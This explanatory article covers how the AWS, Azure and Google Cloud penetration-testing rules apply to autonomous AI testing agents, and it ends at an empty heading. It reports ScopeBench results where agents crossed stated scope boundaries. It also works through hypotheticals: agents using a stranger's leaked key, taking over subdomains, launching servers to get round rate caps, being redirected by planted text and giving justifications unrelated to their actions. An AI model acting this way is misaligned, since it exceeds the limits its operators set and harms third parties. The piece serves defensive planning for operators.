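# Cloud penetration-testing rules and autonomous AI agents: AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud

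## Cloud accounts, penetration tests and autonomous agents

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system to find weaknesses before criminals do. Many organisations now keep their systems in the cloud, so testing them means attacking computers that belong to somebody else. The large cloud providers publish rules for this. Amazon Web Services (AWS) lists the services customers may test and requires them to check their tools in advance. Microsoft's rules for Azure cover secrets, traffic and when to stop. Google Cloud's rules are only a few sentences long.

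The companies wrote these rules with human testers and conventional tools in mind. Customers now also run autonomous agents, which are AI models that choose their own sequence of actions and carry them out through tools, without a person approving each one. An agent can log in, look around, find a password and use it, and its operator may learn of the password only afterwards.

### What the customer rents

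A customer holds an account with the provider (an AWS account, an Azure subscription or tenant, or a Google Cloud project) and rents servers, databases and storage inside it. The underlying hardware, networks and managed services belong to the provider, and many customers share them.

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers under what they call "shared responsibility". Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS handles security "of" the cloud, from the buildings up to the software layer that splits one physical machine among several customers. The customer handles security "in" the cloud, which covers what it puts there. The customer's share depends on the service. A customer who rents a plain server (EC2) has to patch the operating system, maintain the applications and set the firewall. With the storage service S3, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform,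 and the customer manages only the data, its encryption and the permissions.

Google Cloud describes the same sliding scale, in which the provider is always responsible for the underlying network and infrastructure, and the customer for its data and access policies. Similarly, Microsoft says Azure customers are always responsible for their data, endpoints, accounts and access management.

A lot goes wrong with access policies. The identity and access management (IAM) system controls what each user or program may do in a customer account. Google Cloud attributes most cloud security breaches to misconfiguration, and customers are responsible for many of the settings involved. A customer therefore has good reason to attack its own account before anyone else does.

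### From a web page to the control plane

Suppose a small online shop on AWS has a web server, a database of orders and a storage bucket (roughly, a folder) of invoices. The server has to read the invoices, so the shop gives it an IAM role, a set of permissions that a program can take on. A second role, for the nightly backup, can copy the whole database. Someone in a hurry once let the server's role switch to the backup role, and nobody removed that permission.

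The server needs credentials to use its role. AWS supplies them through the instance metadata service, at an internal address that only software on the server can reach. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that the credentials are temporary and change often, so customers don't have to store passwords on the machine.

Suppose the shop's website lets visitors add a picture by typing in its web address. An attacker types in the address of the metadata service instead. The server fetches it as it would any picture and returns the role's credentials to the attacker. Datadog Security Labs' *Misconfiguration Spotlight* (2023) calls this technique, server-side request forgery, common among cloud attackers. They want access to the control plane, the provider's interfaces for creating, changing and deleting cloud resources and permissions.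 With the credentials, the attacker can send commands straight to AWS to list the buckets, copy the invoices, switch to the backup role and copy the database.

The attack began in the shop's own software and ended at interfaces that AWS runs for all its customers. A tester working with the shop's permission would follow the same path.

Paige Thompson, a former Amazon employee, took much the same route in 2019. According to the indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Paige A. Thompson* (2021), Thompson scanned for servers with misconfigured web application firewalls, sent them commands that returned the credentials for the servers' roles, listed the storage buckets and copied the contents to a server at home. More than 30 organisations lost data, including the bank Capital One, whose stolen files covered about 100 million credit card applicants. Capital One paid an $80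 million fine and $190 million to settle customers' lawsuits, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*.

AWS later released a version of the metadata service that requires software to open a session before it can retrieve any data, which most attacks of this sort cannot do. Customers have to enforce the new version, though, and Datadog Security Labs estimated that as many as 93 percent of EC2 servers did not have it enforced in September 2022. Meanwhile, attackers have become faster. On 28 November 2025, researchers at the security firm Sysdig observed an intruder with AI assistance go from first access to administrator of an AWS environment in eight minutes (Brucato and Clark, 2026, *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*).

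### Why the provider has a say

AWS has rules on how the shop may attack the server it pays for, partly because a test can affect other customers. Microsoft's *Penetration Testing Rules of Engagement*, an earlier version of its current rules, explained that the same infrastructure often hosts several customers' assets, so a careless test can hurt people who never agreed to it. A flood of requests aimed at one server also travels over network equipment that others use. The March 2022 version of AWS's *Penetration Testing* made customers liable for any damage their tests did to AWS or to other customers. Google's *Cloud Security FAQ* likewise says that a test may affect only the customer's own projects.

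The rest of the answer is that a provider detects abuse by watching its network traffic for attacks, and it cannot tell from the traffic whether the owner agreed to them. When AWS introduced its procedure for penetration tests, it explained that such tests normally broke its acceptable use policy, the contract terms on prohibited uses of the service, because they were "often indistinguishable from real attacks". Customers therefore asked permission first, so AWS knew not to respond as if their servers were under attack.

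The providers have mostly dropped that arrangement. AWS now lets customers run penetration tests on resources in their own accounts without approval, and Microsoft dropped the requirement for Azure on 15 June 2017. Azure China still asks for requests seven days ahead, for the original reason. Customers elsewhere no longer have to file a request, but this also means the provider no longer hears about the owner's consent. Microsoft now warns that its automated systems occasionally flag legitimate tests, and advises customers to keep their authorisation documents within reach. Its current rules also let it interrupt an attack in progress, whether or not the attack is part of a valid test. Google offers customers an appeal, with an answer within two business days, if its algorithms mistake their intentional activity for a break-in.

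Defenders also cannot tell from the software alone who is running it, or with whose consent. In October 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* warned of intruders who use ARTEX and similar agent-based penetration-testing frameworks.

### Consent, contract and law

A tester needs three permissions, and people easily take one for another.

The owner of the resources has to consent to the test. If the shop hires a security firm, the shop gives that consent, and for Azure, Microsoft requires it to be explicit and in writing. Microsoft says it does not grant authorisation on the customer's behalf, so a firm that follows all of Microsoft's rules still has no right to attack a shop that never hired it. The consent covers a scope, meaning the systems and actions that the test may include. The shop can consent only for what it controls, not for AWS or another business on the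 same hardware.

The provider's contract terms also apply. Microsoft prohibits denial-of-service testing, which aims to make a system unavailable, even if the shop agrees to let a tester take its own website offline. A customer who breaks the terms can lose the account, and Microsoft also reserves the right to take legal action.

The main US computer crime law prohibits obtaining information from a computer "without authorization", and Thompson's trial centered on two readings of that phrase, The Chronicle reported. The servers had accepted the stolen credentials and run the commands, but prosecutors argued that the person sending them had no authority to do so. The jury convicted Thompson in June 2022. Shortly before, the Department of Justice had announced that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the law, as Law Street Media's *Jury Finds Ex-Amazon Worker Guilty of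 Computer Access Crimes* noted. That policy applies only to US federal prosecutors and does not stop a cloud provider from closing an account.

Thompson's case also shows why an IAM permission is no substitute for any of the three. A credential can work even when the person using it has no authorization to do so. A human tester who finds a stranger's password in a log file will normally understand this, but an agent may or may not act accordingly.

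### Who chooses the next step

A conventional scanner such as Nessus runs checks that its makers wrote in advance. Before a test, its operator can read the settings to see which checks it will run, try it on a spare machine, and be fairly confident that it will do the same thing in the real account. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, call such tools deterministic, meaning that repeated runs give mostly the same output except when a target is unstable.

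A human tester decides what to do during the test. The work runs from reconnaissance through scanning and exploitation to gaining higher privileges, moving to other systems and writing the report. Each stage depends on the results of the last, so no client could list the steps in advance. But the tester has read the rules, can stop and call someone when in doubt, and can explain the decision later. Microsoft's current rules are written with such a person in mind and define penetration testing as the work of "authorized security experts".

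Like a human tester, an autonomous agent makes choices during the test. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes agents that can adapt their strategy from stage to stage without human intervention. People and agents can both be unpredictable, but the usual ways of checking choices work less well for an agent. A rehearsal is less informative than it is with a scanner, because the same agent may act differently on the next run. Happe and colleagues add that safeguards that worked before may fail after the operator switches to a newer model or the model's maker upgrades it, even if nobody has changed the tool itself. Text planted on a web page can redirect an agent to attack another site. Asking the agent afterwards why it did something does not help much, since a language model can produce a justification unrelated to the action.

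Requiring a person to approve every command before it runs would end the agent's autonomy and most of the saving in labour. An easier alternative is to write the limits into the agent's instructions. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) gave its agent a list of address ranges on a university network and an instruction, with "NOT" in capitals, not to go outside them.

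*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow such instructions, using 30 tasks. In one, the agent has an ordinary user's login to a helpdesk and must check whether that user can read a code in a restricted ticket. Its instructions forbid changing who owns a ticket. The agent can read the code only if it finds an internal function and reassigns the ticket to itself, so an agent that follows its instructions tries to open the ticket, fails and stops. In all 30 tasks, the agent can reach the goal only by crossing a stated boundary. Across eight models, the share of runs that crossed the boundary ranged from 13 to 66 percent, or from about 4 to 62 percent after a correction for the AI judge flagging too many runs.

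Those figures overstate what an operator should expect in ordinary work, where there is usually a permitted way to finish the job. The tasks also all involved web applications rather than cloud accounts. Two findings are still relevant here. Presenting the limits as formal rules of engagement, with headings for what was in and out of scope, made no consistent difference. A model's skill was also a poor predictor of whether it obeyed the limits. Claude Opus 4.8 solved more of the unrestricted tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6, yet it stayed in scope in 70 percent of its restricted runs, compared with 34 percent for Sonnet.

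### Why run agents in real accounts

Security testing is an obvious use for autonomous agents, because skilled testers are scarce and too expensive for many organisations, and an agent can repeat a test whenever the software changes. AWS put its own penetration-testing agent on general sale in March 2026, according to Happe and colleagues. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has published a standard for autonomous testing platforms, in which 26 of the 173 requirements concern scope.

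Other operators, such as AI developers and government institutes, have AI models attack networks to learn how dangerous the models have become, often in simulations. Testing in a real cloud account adds live permissions, the provider's actual interfaces and alarms that may go off. It also makes the test subject to the provider's terms, which apply equally to a bank and to a researcher with a throwaway account.

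Anyone who accepts those terms promises that the test will not flood systems with requests, use someone else's password or reach beyond the account. It is unclear whether an operator who cannot predict an agent's steps can make that promise. Happe and colleagues suggest an analogy with an employer or other principal, who stays responsible for the foreseeable actions of whoever acts on the principal's behalf. The analogy does not settle who is responsible for unforeseen actions, and a provider whose other customers have lost service is unlikely to care much whether the operator foresaw the cause. But an operator may not need to foresee every step, because a limit outside the model, such as a network block, a permission boundary or a cap on the rate of requests, can make a forbidden action impossible whatever the agent chooses. Whether such a limit can replace prediction depends on what each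 rule forbids.

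## Amazon Web Services: permitted services and the duty to check tools in advance

AWS spreads its testing rules over several pages. The main page, the penetration testing policy, lists the services that customers may attack, bans some kinds of attack and sets conditions for testing tools. Other pages cover stress tests, simulated traffic floods and research into AWS's own products, while the customer agreement covers suspension and liability. AWS revises all of these documents from time to time, so the rules that apply depend on the date.

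### Which services customers may test

In March 2019, AWS stopped requiring approval for tests of eight kinds of service. Its March 2022 policy listed the same eight: EC2 servers with their network gateways and load balancers, the databases RDS and Aurora, the content delivery network CloudFront, API Gateway, the code-running service Lambda, and the simpler hosting products Lightsail and Elastic Beanstalk.

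The list has grown since then. *What Is AWS Penetration Testing*, a guide dated November 2025 from the testing firm Cobalt, also lists AWS's web application firewall, two container services (ECS and Fargate), AppSync, OpenSearch, FSx and Transit Gateway.

The rules are less clear for services that are not on the list. In a help article, AWS tells customers that they need no approval for penetration tests "against or from resources on your AWS account", though it also refers them to the policy. AWS's *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer* is stricter, prohibiting all customer penetration tests of Connect, a call-centre product, and noting that Connect is not among the permitted services. Cobalt advises customers to ask AWS before testing anything that is not on the list. It is safer not to test such a service until AWS agrees.

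An operator therefore has to define an agent's scope service by service. If the shop from the earlier example also runs its phone line on Connect, an agent told to test "everything in our account" may start probing Connect. The operator can reinforce this limit by denying the agent's credentials access to any service outside the scope.

### Attacks through the control plane

IAM is not on the 2022 list or on Cobalt's longer one, which matters because the attack on the shop depends on switching from the server's role to the backup role. Yet Blaze, a security firm, offers IAM privilege escalation testing in a listing on AWS's own marketplace, and Cobalt names IAM as one of the main areas that an AWS test covers. However, Alert Logic's *Do you need approval from Amazon Web Services to run vulnerability scans* tells customers that they may not scan S3 or the EC2 API endpoints, the addresses that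 receive commands for EC2.

These positions are compatible if the shop's settings and AWS's software count as separate targets. When the server's role switches to the backup role, IAM is correctly applying a permission that the shop granted by mistake. Similarly, when AWS reviews bug reports, it does not accept "changes made using valid credentials that were correctly authorized" as a vulnerability. The March 2022 policy also defined a security assessment as any activity meant to find out whether security controls exist and work among the customer's own assets, and an IAM permission is such a control. On this reading, the shop may test whether one role can reach another, but may not look for bugs in IAM itself.

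That is an inference from AWS's definitions, and the list of services does not confirm it. The rules for S3 are even less clear. In a white paper, Cobalt lists applications hosted on S3 as permitted targets but says that targeting S3 buckets is strictly prohibited. Its guide nevertheless recommends checking the permissions and encryption of S3 storage. Reading a bucket's settings is presumably fine, but a customer should get an answer from AWS before using the server's role to copy invoices out of the shop's own bucket, as a real intruder would.

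An agent can easily move from testing a customer's settings to testing AWS's software. Suppose it asks to take on the backup role and AWS refuses. A human tester would probably note that the control works. An agent might then send malformed requests to see whether IAM mishandles one, which would be testing AWS's service. Both kinds of request go to the same address, so a network block cannot separate them. A permission boundary, which caps what a role can do, can stop valid commands from succeeding but cannot stop the agent from sending malformed ones. The operator has to rely on the agent's instructions, on tools that send only well-formed commands, or on someone watching the log.

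### Flaws in AWS's own services

Customers may not test AWS's services or the infrastructure behind them, but a permitted test can still reveal a flaw in either. AWS asks customers who find one to contact its security team immediately. The March 2022 policy required them to report the flaw within 24 hours of finishing the test.

A human tester who finds a vulnerability in an AWS product knows about it immediately, but an agent may record one in a long log that the operator doesn't plan to read until the next week. The 24-hour reporting period starts when the test ends, whether or not anyone has read the log, so the operator needs to have someone review it the same day.

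AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* sets different terms for researchers who study AWS's products. AWS treats good-faith research as authorised and promises not to sue over it or report the researcher, a protection known as a safe harbour. These terms override other AWS terms where they conflict, so researchers can apparently do some things that the testing policy forbids customers to do. In return, researchers may use only their own accounts, or others for which they have written permission from AWS or the owner. They must do no more than they need to demonstrate a flaw, and must report a potential flaw within 72 hours of identifying it. If they come across user data, they must stop and report immediately.

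The safe harbour does not cover research that targets other AWS customers. AWS's examples include entering another customer's environment, phishing, impersonating AWS or any other company, flooding, brute forcing of any type, and cycling through IP addresses or other resources. In any test, one customer's permission covers only that customer's own accounts and resources, and AWS's promise does not bind third parties. If research falls outside the good-faith terms, the researcher may lose resources or the whole account, and AWS may take legal action or refer the case to the police.

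An operator should be cautious about relying on the safe harbour for an agent. The agent may read a whole file of personal information and move on to the next before anyone notices that it has opened the first. AWS also requires the research to consist exclusively of good-faith work on security flaws, with the safety of devices or services as its primary goal, so an AI developer who wants to measure how well a model attacks networks may not qualify. AWS encourages researchers to submit their planned methods beforehand, and a developer planning such an experiment has good reason to do so.

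### Banned attacks

The March 2022 policy banned denial of service, real or simulated, outside AWS's separate programme for it. It also banned port flooding, protocol flooding and request flooding, such as floods of logins or API calls. The only other banned activity was zone walking through Route 53, AWS's domain name service, which means going through a domain's records one after another to list every name in it.

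AWS did not say how many requests count as a flood. In March 2019 it advised testers to keep scans below 1 gigabit per second or 10,000 requests per second, and to exclude the smallest types of server. By July 2020, AWS had removed this advice from the page. That version and the 2022 version still required tests to stay within limits on "network bandwidth, requests per minute, and instance type", but gave no figures.

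So operators have to set their own request limit, and the old advice is only a rough guide. An agent that tries 500 passwords a second on the shop's login page stays far below 10,000 requests a second, but AWS could still call that login flooding, and the shop's small server might fail.

Cobalt's guide also lists bans on hijacking or pharming through Route 53 (redirecting visitors to a false address), taking over S3 buckets or subdomains, and outbound testing on API Gateway. Of these, the takeover bans are the easiest for an agent to break without doing anything that looks like an attack. Suppose the shop once ran a sale on a separate subdomain, then deleted the site but left the domain record pointing to it. Whoever claims the abandoned resource controls what visitors to that subdomain see. Testers like to prove such a finding by claiming the resource themselves. An agent could do this with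 one valid command from its own account, without a stolen password or any unusual traffic. Its operator has to tell it to report the leftover record and stop there, since a rate cap would not prevent the takeover.

### When AWS wants notice

Exercises other than an ordinary penetration test need a request, and AWS calls most of them "simulated events".

| Activity | Notice to AWS |
|---|---|
| Penetration test of permitted services in the customer's own account | None |
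| Red, blue or purple team exercise, capture the flag, disaster recovery, simulated phishing, malware testing | Simulated event request |
| Network stress test above the limits in the EC2 testing policy | Simulated event request, at least 14 business days ahead |
| Simulated flood by an approved partner, within AWS's caps | None |
| Simulated flood above the caps, or by another firm | Exception request, at least 14 days ahead |

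The request must describe the planned event in detail, and in 2022 AWS also asked for the dates, the accounts and assets involved, and a phone number. It promised that a person would reply within two business days, but only to confirm receipt. In 2020 AWS reviewed each request by hand, which could take seven days or longer.

The planned events are difficult to describe when an agent will choose its own steps. An operator can describe the starting point, the goal, the reachable systems and the limits, and state that the order of attack is unknown. It may also be hard to tell whether a request is necessary. A red team imitates a real intruder, often without warning the defenders. An agent told to get as far as it can from one stolen credential is doing much the same thing, even if its operator calls the exercise a penetration test.

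Cobalt also reports that any test involving remote command and control (C2) of the customer's AWS environment needs advance approval through the simulated event form. C2 is how an intruder sends orders to machines after breaking into them, usually through a small program left on each one. The March 2022 policy had no such rule, and AWS's help article does not mention C2, although red-team exercises and malware tests, both on its list, often involve it. *redStack*, a training lab for red teams, also instructs users to submit the form before hosting C2 software on AWS. The rule is therefore plausible, but its exact wording matters, and Cobalt only paraphrases it.

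It makes more sense to judge whether an agent is running C2 by what happens on the target than to take the paraphrase literally. An agent that scans the shop's server from a test machine is not running C2, but it is once it breaks in and makes the server connect back for further orders. Taken literally, the paraphrase covers almost every agent, because the model usually runs on its maker's computers and sends commands over the internet to a machine that carries them out. If that machine is in the customer's AWS account, somebody is commanding part of the account remotely. The same is true of an administrator who logs in from home, and AWS presumably doesn't want a form for that.

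Opening such a connection is a normal step after a successful break-in, and an agent may do it without asking. The operator can file the form beforehand, or block outgoing connections from the target so that the attempt fails. Filing is less disruptive than a suspended account, though it may delay the test by a week or more.

### Stress tests and simulated floods

AWS distinguishes network stress tests from distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) tests by their purpose. In a stress test, the customer sends a large volume of legitimate or test traffic from EC2 to a target that is meant to receive it and should be able to handle it. A DDoS test is intended to overwhelm the target, and AWS prohibits customers from launching such network floods from EC2.

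AWS's 2019 policy, *Network Stress Test*, required customers to submit a form if their test would send more than 1 gigabit, or 1 billion packets, per second for over a minute. The requirement also applied if the traffic looked malicious or might affect anyone besides the target. The June 2026 version, *Amazon EC2 Testing Policy*, no longer contains the traffic-volume threshold. AWS now warns that it may reshape traffic when surges exceed 25 gigabits per second, or 100 on some routes and in some regions. The help article still tells customers to file a request if they plan to exceed "the limits outlined in the policy", but customers who look for those limits will find only the two figures for reshaping traffic, which are not obviously limits on customers.

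None of this gives a penetration-testing agent a larger allowance. The 2019 policy expressly left security tests to the penetration testing policy, and a target's consent to a burst of ordinary page requests does not cover a burst of attacks.

AWS has a separate *DDoS Simulation Testing Policy* for customers who want to test their defences against a simulated attack. An AWS-approved partner must run the simulation, and the target must belong to an account subscribed to Shield Advanced, AWS's paid DDoS protection. The simulation may not exceed 20 gigabits per second or 50,000 requests per second. Traffic is also limited to 5 million packets per second for CloudFront and 50,000 for any other resource. AWS can order the partner to stop at any time. The traffic may not come from AWS, so an agent on an EC2 server cannot run a DDoS simulation under the standard terms, even at low volume.

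### The clause on tools

AWS lets customers choose their own testing tools, and the restrictions all concern denial of service. Its March 2022 policy covered exploitation, injection and fuzzing (feeding a program malformed input to see what breaks), with public or private, commercial or open-source tools.

First, no tool may carry out or simulate a DoS attack on any AWS asset, including the customer's own. A tool may still read a program's version number and compare it with a list of versions known to be vulnerable to DoS. It may also crash a running process if the exploit requires that, provided it does so without flooding. AWS banned every other way to create, demonstrate or detect a DoS condition. A tester who suspects that one odd request would freeze the shop's web server can look up the server's version but cannot send the request.

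AWS also restricted tools that were capable of denial of service (DoS), even if they never caused it. The rule covered tools that offer DoS as a feature and tools that can cause it "silently/inherently if used inappropriately". Customers could not use either kind for any part of a test unless it had an "explicit ability to DISABLE, DISARM, or otherwise render HARMLESS" its DoS capability.

AWS made the customer solely responsible for making sure that the tool was properly configured and did not perform DoS attacks. The customer had to "independently validate" this before testing any AWS asset, so a seller's assurance would presumably not be enough. If the customer hired a testing firm, the customer also had to make sure that the firm followed the policy.

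The operator of a conventional scanner can meet these duties in an afternoon by switching off the dangerous checks, running the scanner against a spare machine and measuring the traffic. An agent with a command line has no fixed set of checks to switch off. It can write a short program that sends requests in a loop, perhaps to guess a password faster, and may unintentionally flood the target. The March 2019 policy already contained the clause in the same words, and AWS did not mention AI agents in it then or in 2022.

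### Does the clause bar agents?

There is a serious argument that it does. An agent that can write and run programs can cause denial of service, in AWS's words, "inherently if used inappropriately", so it must have an explicit way to disable that ability. An instruction not to flood anything hardly qualifies, since the models in ScopeBench often crossed boundaries set by their instructions. Removing the command line would work, but the agent could then do little. Validation also looks impossible, because an agent that floods nothing in a rehearsal may still do so in the next run. On this reading, the customer may not use the agent for any part of the test.

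This argument would also bar human testers, who can write the same ten-line loop with the command line and programming language on their laptops. If AWS meant to ban every tool that could be used to create a flood, its promise of free choice would be empty. AWS said in the same policy that it aimed to give customers flexibility while protecting other customers and the quality of the service. AWS also sells its own autonomous testing agent, which does not settle what its customers may do but makes a general objection to agents unlikely.

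Alternatively, "render harmless" can be read as a condition that an external limit can meet. The operator runs the agent on a machine whose only network route passes through a device that caps the rate of requests and connections. The agent can still write a flooding program, but most of the flood never leaves the machine. This reading stretches the wording slightly, since "the tool" has to mean the agent together with the machine and the cap, but it is reasonable because AWS wrote about tools and services as the customer configures and uses them.

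This reading also lets a person validate the cap before the test by logging in to the agent's machine, running the worst flooding program available against a spare target outside AWS and measuring the traffic that arrives. If the cap holds, it will also hold for the agent's programs, even after a model upgrade.

But the cap covers only one route. Suppose the agent takes over the shop's backup role, and that role can start new servers. The agent can then launch ten servers through the control plane with a few slow, ordinary commands and have each send traffic from inside AWS, where the cap does not apply. Limiting the agent's own credentials does not help, because it is now using the shop's. The operator has to find out what the roles the agent could reach are able to do, and block the creation of servers and functions across the account during the test.

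A test can cause denial of service (DoS) without sending many requests. One command can stop the shop's server or delete its database, and a few dozen wrong passwords can lock customers out of their accounts. AWS banned causing a DoS condition in any manner, and a cap on requests doesn't prevent these actions. Restricting permissions can block the first two. To prevent account lockouts, the operator needs a much lower limit on login attempts than on other requests, or test accounts that no real customer uses.

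The second reading is better because it fits the clause's purpose and the first leads to absurd results. Still, an agent with an open network connection and only an instruction not to flood anything fails under both readings, because nothing has made its ability to flood harmless and nobody has done any validation. Because AWS required customers to ensure the result, even careful validation would not excuse a flood that got through.

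### Abuse reports and damage

AWS forwards complaints about traffic from a customer's account to that customer. AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs* lists intrusion attempts as abuse, along with spam, phishing and DDoS. AWS identifies the account from evidence such as the IP address in use at the time, then writes to the account's primary contact and to its security contact, if there is one. Customers can dispute the notice or, in exceptional cases, ask for more time. If they do not respond within 24 hours, AWS may block their resources or suspend the account.

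An operator who leaves an agent running from Friday evening to Monday morning could therefore lose the account before reading the notice. Under its testing policy, AWS also asks the customer for the root cause and the steps taken to prevent a recurrence. A full record of the agent's commands will usually show which program sent the traffic. As a preventive step, blocking such traffic at the network level is more convincing than adding an instruction to the prompt.

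Under its customer agreement of June 2026, AWS may suspend an account immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS services or to any third party, or could harm other customers' systems. AWS can do this before anyone complains or any damage occurs. The customer must keep paying fees during the suspension, and AWS may close the account immediately if the problem cannot be remedied.

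The agreement leaves little room for the defence that an agent acted on its own. Customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, except to the extent that AWS's breach of the agreement caused it. This responsibility does not depend on whether a court would regard the agent as an employee, a contractor or software.

Who pays depends on who suffers the loss. If the shop's agent knocks another business offline and that business brings a claim against AWS, the shop has to defend AWS and cover the losses, without any cap. For AWS's own losses, the agreement limits each side's liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months for the services involved. A shop that spends $500 a month on those services would owe AWS at most $6,000, and a researcher with a new account might owe almost nothing. This cap probably applies to damage from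 testing. AWS could argue otherwise, because its testing policy makes customers responsible for "any damages" to AWS, but AWS also made the tests subject to the customer agreement, which does not name the testing policy among the policies it incorporates. The cap does not apply to ordinary usage fees, so the shop would have to pay for every server its agent started.

The AWS acceptable use policy, last updated in July 2021, prohibits using its services to violate the security, integrity or availability of any network or computer. When deciding whether a customer has broken this rule, AWS may consider the customer's ability and willingness to comply, including any processes for preventing or identifying prohibited activity. An operator could support its case with the results of a flood test done before the run and a log of everything the agent did, though AWS has not promised to accept this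 evidence.

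## Microsoft Azure: rules on secrets, traffic and when to stop

Customers may test any Azure resource that they own or have explicit permission to test, whereas AWS begins with a list of services that customers may attack. Microsoft's *Security Testing Rules of Engagement* limit how customers test, and they apply to everything Microsoft owns or manages except LinkedIn, GitHub and Activision Blizzard. A separate Microsoft guidance article summarises the rules for Azure customers and explains some of them. Microsoft calls the rules the authoritative source, so they take priority if the two differ.

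### What Microsoft allows and forbids

In 2017, Microsoft stopped requiring advance approval for penetration tests of Azure, but not of its other cloud services. When an outside firm does the test, Microsoft wants the owner's written consent in the service agreement before testing begins.

The standard tests are checks for common web flaws, scans for open ports and fuzzing. Microsoft also encourages customers to send surges of traffic to their own applications, set off their own alarms, and create trial accounts to see whether one customer could reach another's data. Customers may also try to break out of some services that many customers share.

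Microsoft prohibits access to other people's data, systems, secrets and storage accounts. It also prohibits denial-of-service testing, excessive traffic, phishing through its services and, in at least some cases, going further after a successful break-in. According to the guidance, the rules do not list the techniques a red team may use, so anything they don't prohibit is allowed. This suits operators who cannot predict an agent's steps, because they only have to rule out the prohibited ones.

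### What Microsoft tightened

The current clauses are fairly new, as Microsoft tightened its rules in several places between May 2024 and January 2026.

| Subject | May 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's secrets | No separate rule | No using, accessing or retrieving them |
| Other people's storage accounts | No separate rule | No interaction |
| Automated testing | No "significant amounts of traffic" | No "excessive traffic" |
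| After a break-in | Nothing beyond "proof of concept" for "infrastructure execution issues" | No post-exploit actions |
| Damage | Customer responsible if caused by breaking the rules | Sentence removed |

The April 2025 version of Microsoft's *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement* also lacked the clauses on secrets and storage, so Microsoft added them within the following nine months. The older texts already banned access to data that was not wholly the tester's own, which would have covered reading files with someone else's key. Now a tester can break the rules just by retrieving the key.

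The change from "significant" to "excessive" in the traffic rule may help testers, since a large test can generate significant traffic without being excessive. Removing the sentence on damage does not help them much, because Microsoft can still suspend or close the account and take legal action.

### Secrets that belong to someone else

Microsoft prohibits testers from using, accessing or retrieving credentials or other secrets that are not their own, "regardless of how they are obtained". The ban explicitly includes publicly leaked secrets.

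Suppose the online shop has moved to Azure and runs an agent in its own tenant. The agent searches public code repositories for passwords that the shop's developers have leaked, as an intruder would. It finds a storage key in a freelancer's repository, but the key belongs to a bakery, another of the freelancer's clients. The agent uses the key to list the bakery's files and reports a serious finding.

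The shop has now broken several rules by using a secret that was not its own, interacting with another customer's storage account and testing that customer's system without permission. It also broke the acceptable use policy in the Product Terms, Microsoft's contract terms for its online services. The policy prohibits any attempt to gain unauthorised access to an account or data, so the shop would be in breach even if the bakery had already cancelled the key and the attempt had failed. The shop's consent to the test makes no difference, because it cannot consent for the bakery.

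Microsoft's legal protection for researchers would not help much either. In its *Bounty Program Guidelines* (2026), Microsoft promises not to take legal action over accidental or good-faith violations of its bug bounty programme's terms. The programme pays for reports of flaws in Microsoft's products, so a shop testing its own website is probably outside it. Microsoft also warns that it cannot bind third parties, so the bakery could still sue or go to the police.

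It is harder to say when the breach began. Read literally, the clause was broken when the agent downloaded the file, but nobody can know that a file contains a stranger's key before opening it. Microsoft tells testers who access data by accident to stop immediately, notify its security response centre, delete the data and mention the access in any vulnerability report. It makes sense to treat a key found by accident the same way. Deleting the key takes more work when an agent found it than when a person did, because the key will also be in the agent's log and perhaps in the records of the company that runs the model.

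A careful human tester would find out whose key it was before using it, and an agent needs a way to do the same without logging in. Storage keys often appear next to the name of their account, which a small program can compare with a list of the shop's accounts. Preventing the agent from signing in with anything it finds is safer still. The operator can keep the approved credentials in a separate program that signs in for the agent, and block every other route to the sign-in service. If the agent finds a key that belongs to the shop, a person can add it to the approved list.

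The agent also needs to distinguish between secrets inside the shop's own tenant. Microsoft does not object to attacks on accounts that the customer owns, but the shop's vault may hold a key from a payment company. Although the key is arguably the shop's own secret, using it would take the agent into the payment company's systems, which the shop cannot authorise anyone to test.

### Storage accounts that belong to someone else

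An agent can break the storage clause without using a secret. Storage account names are unique across Azure and form part of a web address, so intruders look for forgotten files by guessing names. If the shop is called Northgate, an agent might try "northgatebackup" and "northgateinvoices", and one of them may belong to a company in another country. Even if Azure denies the request, the agent has interacted with that company's account.

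Read literally, the clause would also stop an agent from loading a public image from someone else's storage account, as web browsers routinely do. Microsoft presumably means interaction as part of a test. The literal wording would also keep a hired firm out of its client's storage, since the firm doesn't own it, but Microsoft's guidance allows tests with explicit permission.

This clause is fairly easy to enforce from outside the model. The operator can get a list of the shop's storage accounts from the control plane, give it to the agent so it doesn't have to guess, and block all other storage addresses. The block has to cover the shop's servers as well as the agent's machine, because an agent that takes over a server can send requests from there. The block will also stop some harmless downloads, so the operator should install the agent's software beforehand.

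### How much traffic is excessive

Microsoft prohibits automated testing that generates "excessive traffic", but it gives no figure and does not say whether it measures requests, data or the effect on other customers. Its position on load tests gives some indication of what it accepts. The May 2024 text encouraged customers to generate the kind of traffic they expected "during the normal course of business", including surges, and the current rules still encourage tests of surge capacity.

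An operator could therefore measure the shop's usual peak and keep the agent well below it. If the shop handles 200 requests a second on its busiest day, 50 more from the agent would be hard to call excessive. The cap should apply to the whole test, since ten agents sending 50 requests a second each would send 500 in total. The cap should be lower for the control plane, which other customers also use. Microsoft has not endorsed this method and could still object.

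Unlike AWS, Microsoft does not require testers to disable a tool's ability to flood targets and confirm beforehand that it is disabled. An agent with an unrestricted command line therefore breaks Azure's traffic rules only if it sends too much traffic.

Microsoft bans any test that would determine, demonstrate or simulate denial of service, so even a single request can break the rule, as on AWS.

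Only Microsoft-approved partners may simulate a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. In June 2026, Azure customer Katsaras (2026) asked in *DDoS Simulation Test via External WAF (Imperva)* about simulating an attack on their own systems, which sat behind another company's filtering service. A Microsoft moderator replied that the test had to go through an approved partner despite the filter, because the traffic would still reach Azure.

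### Stopping after a break-out

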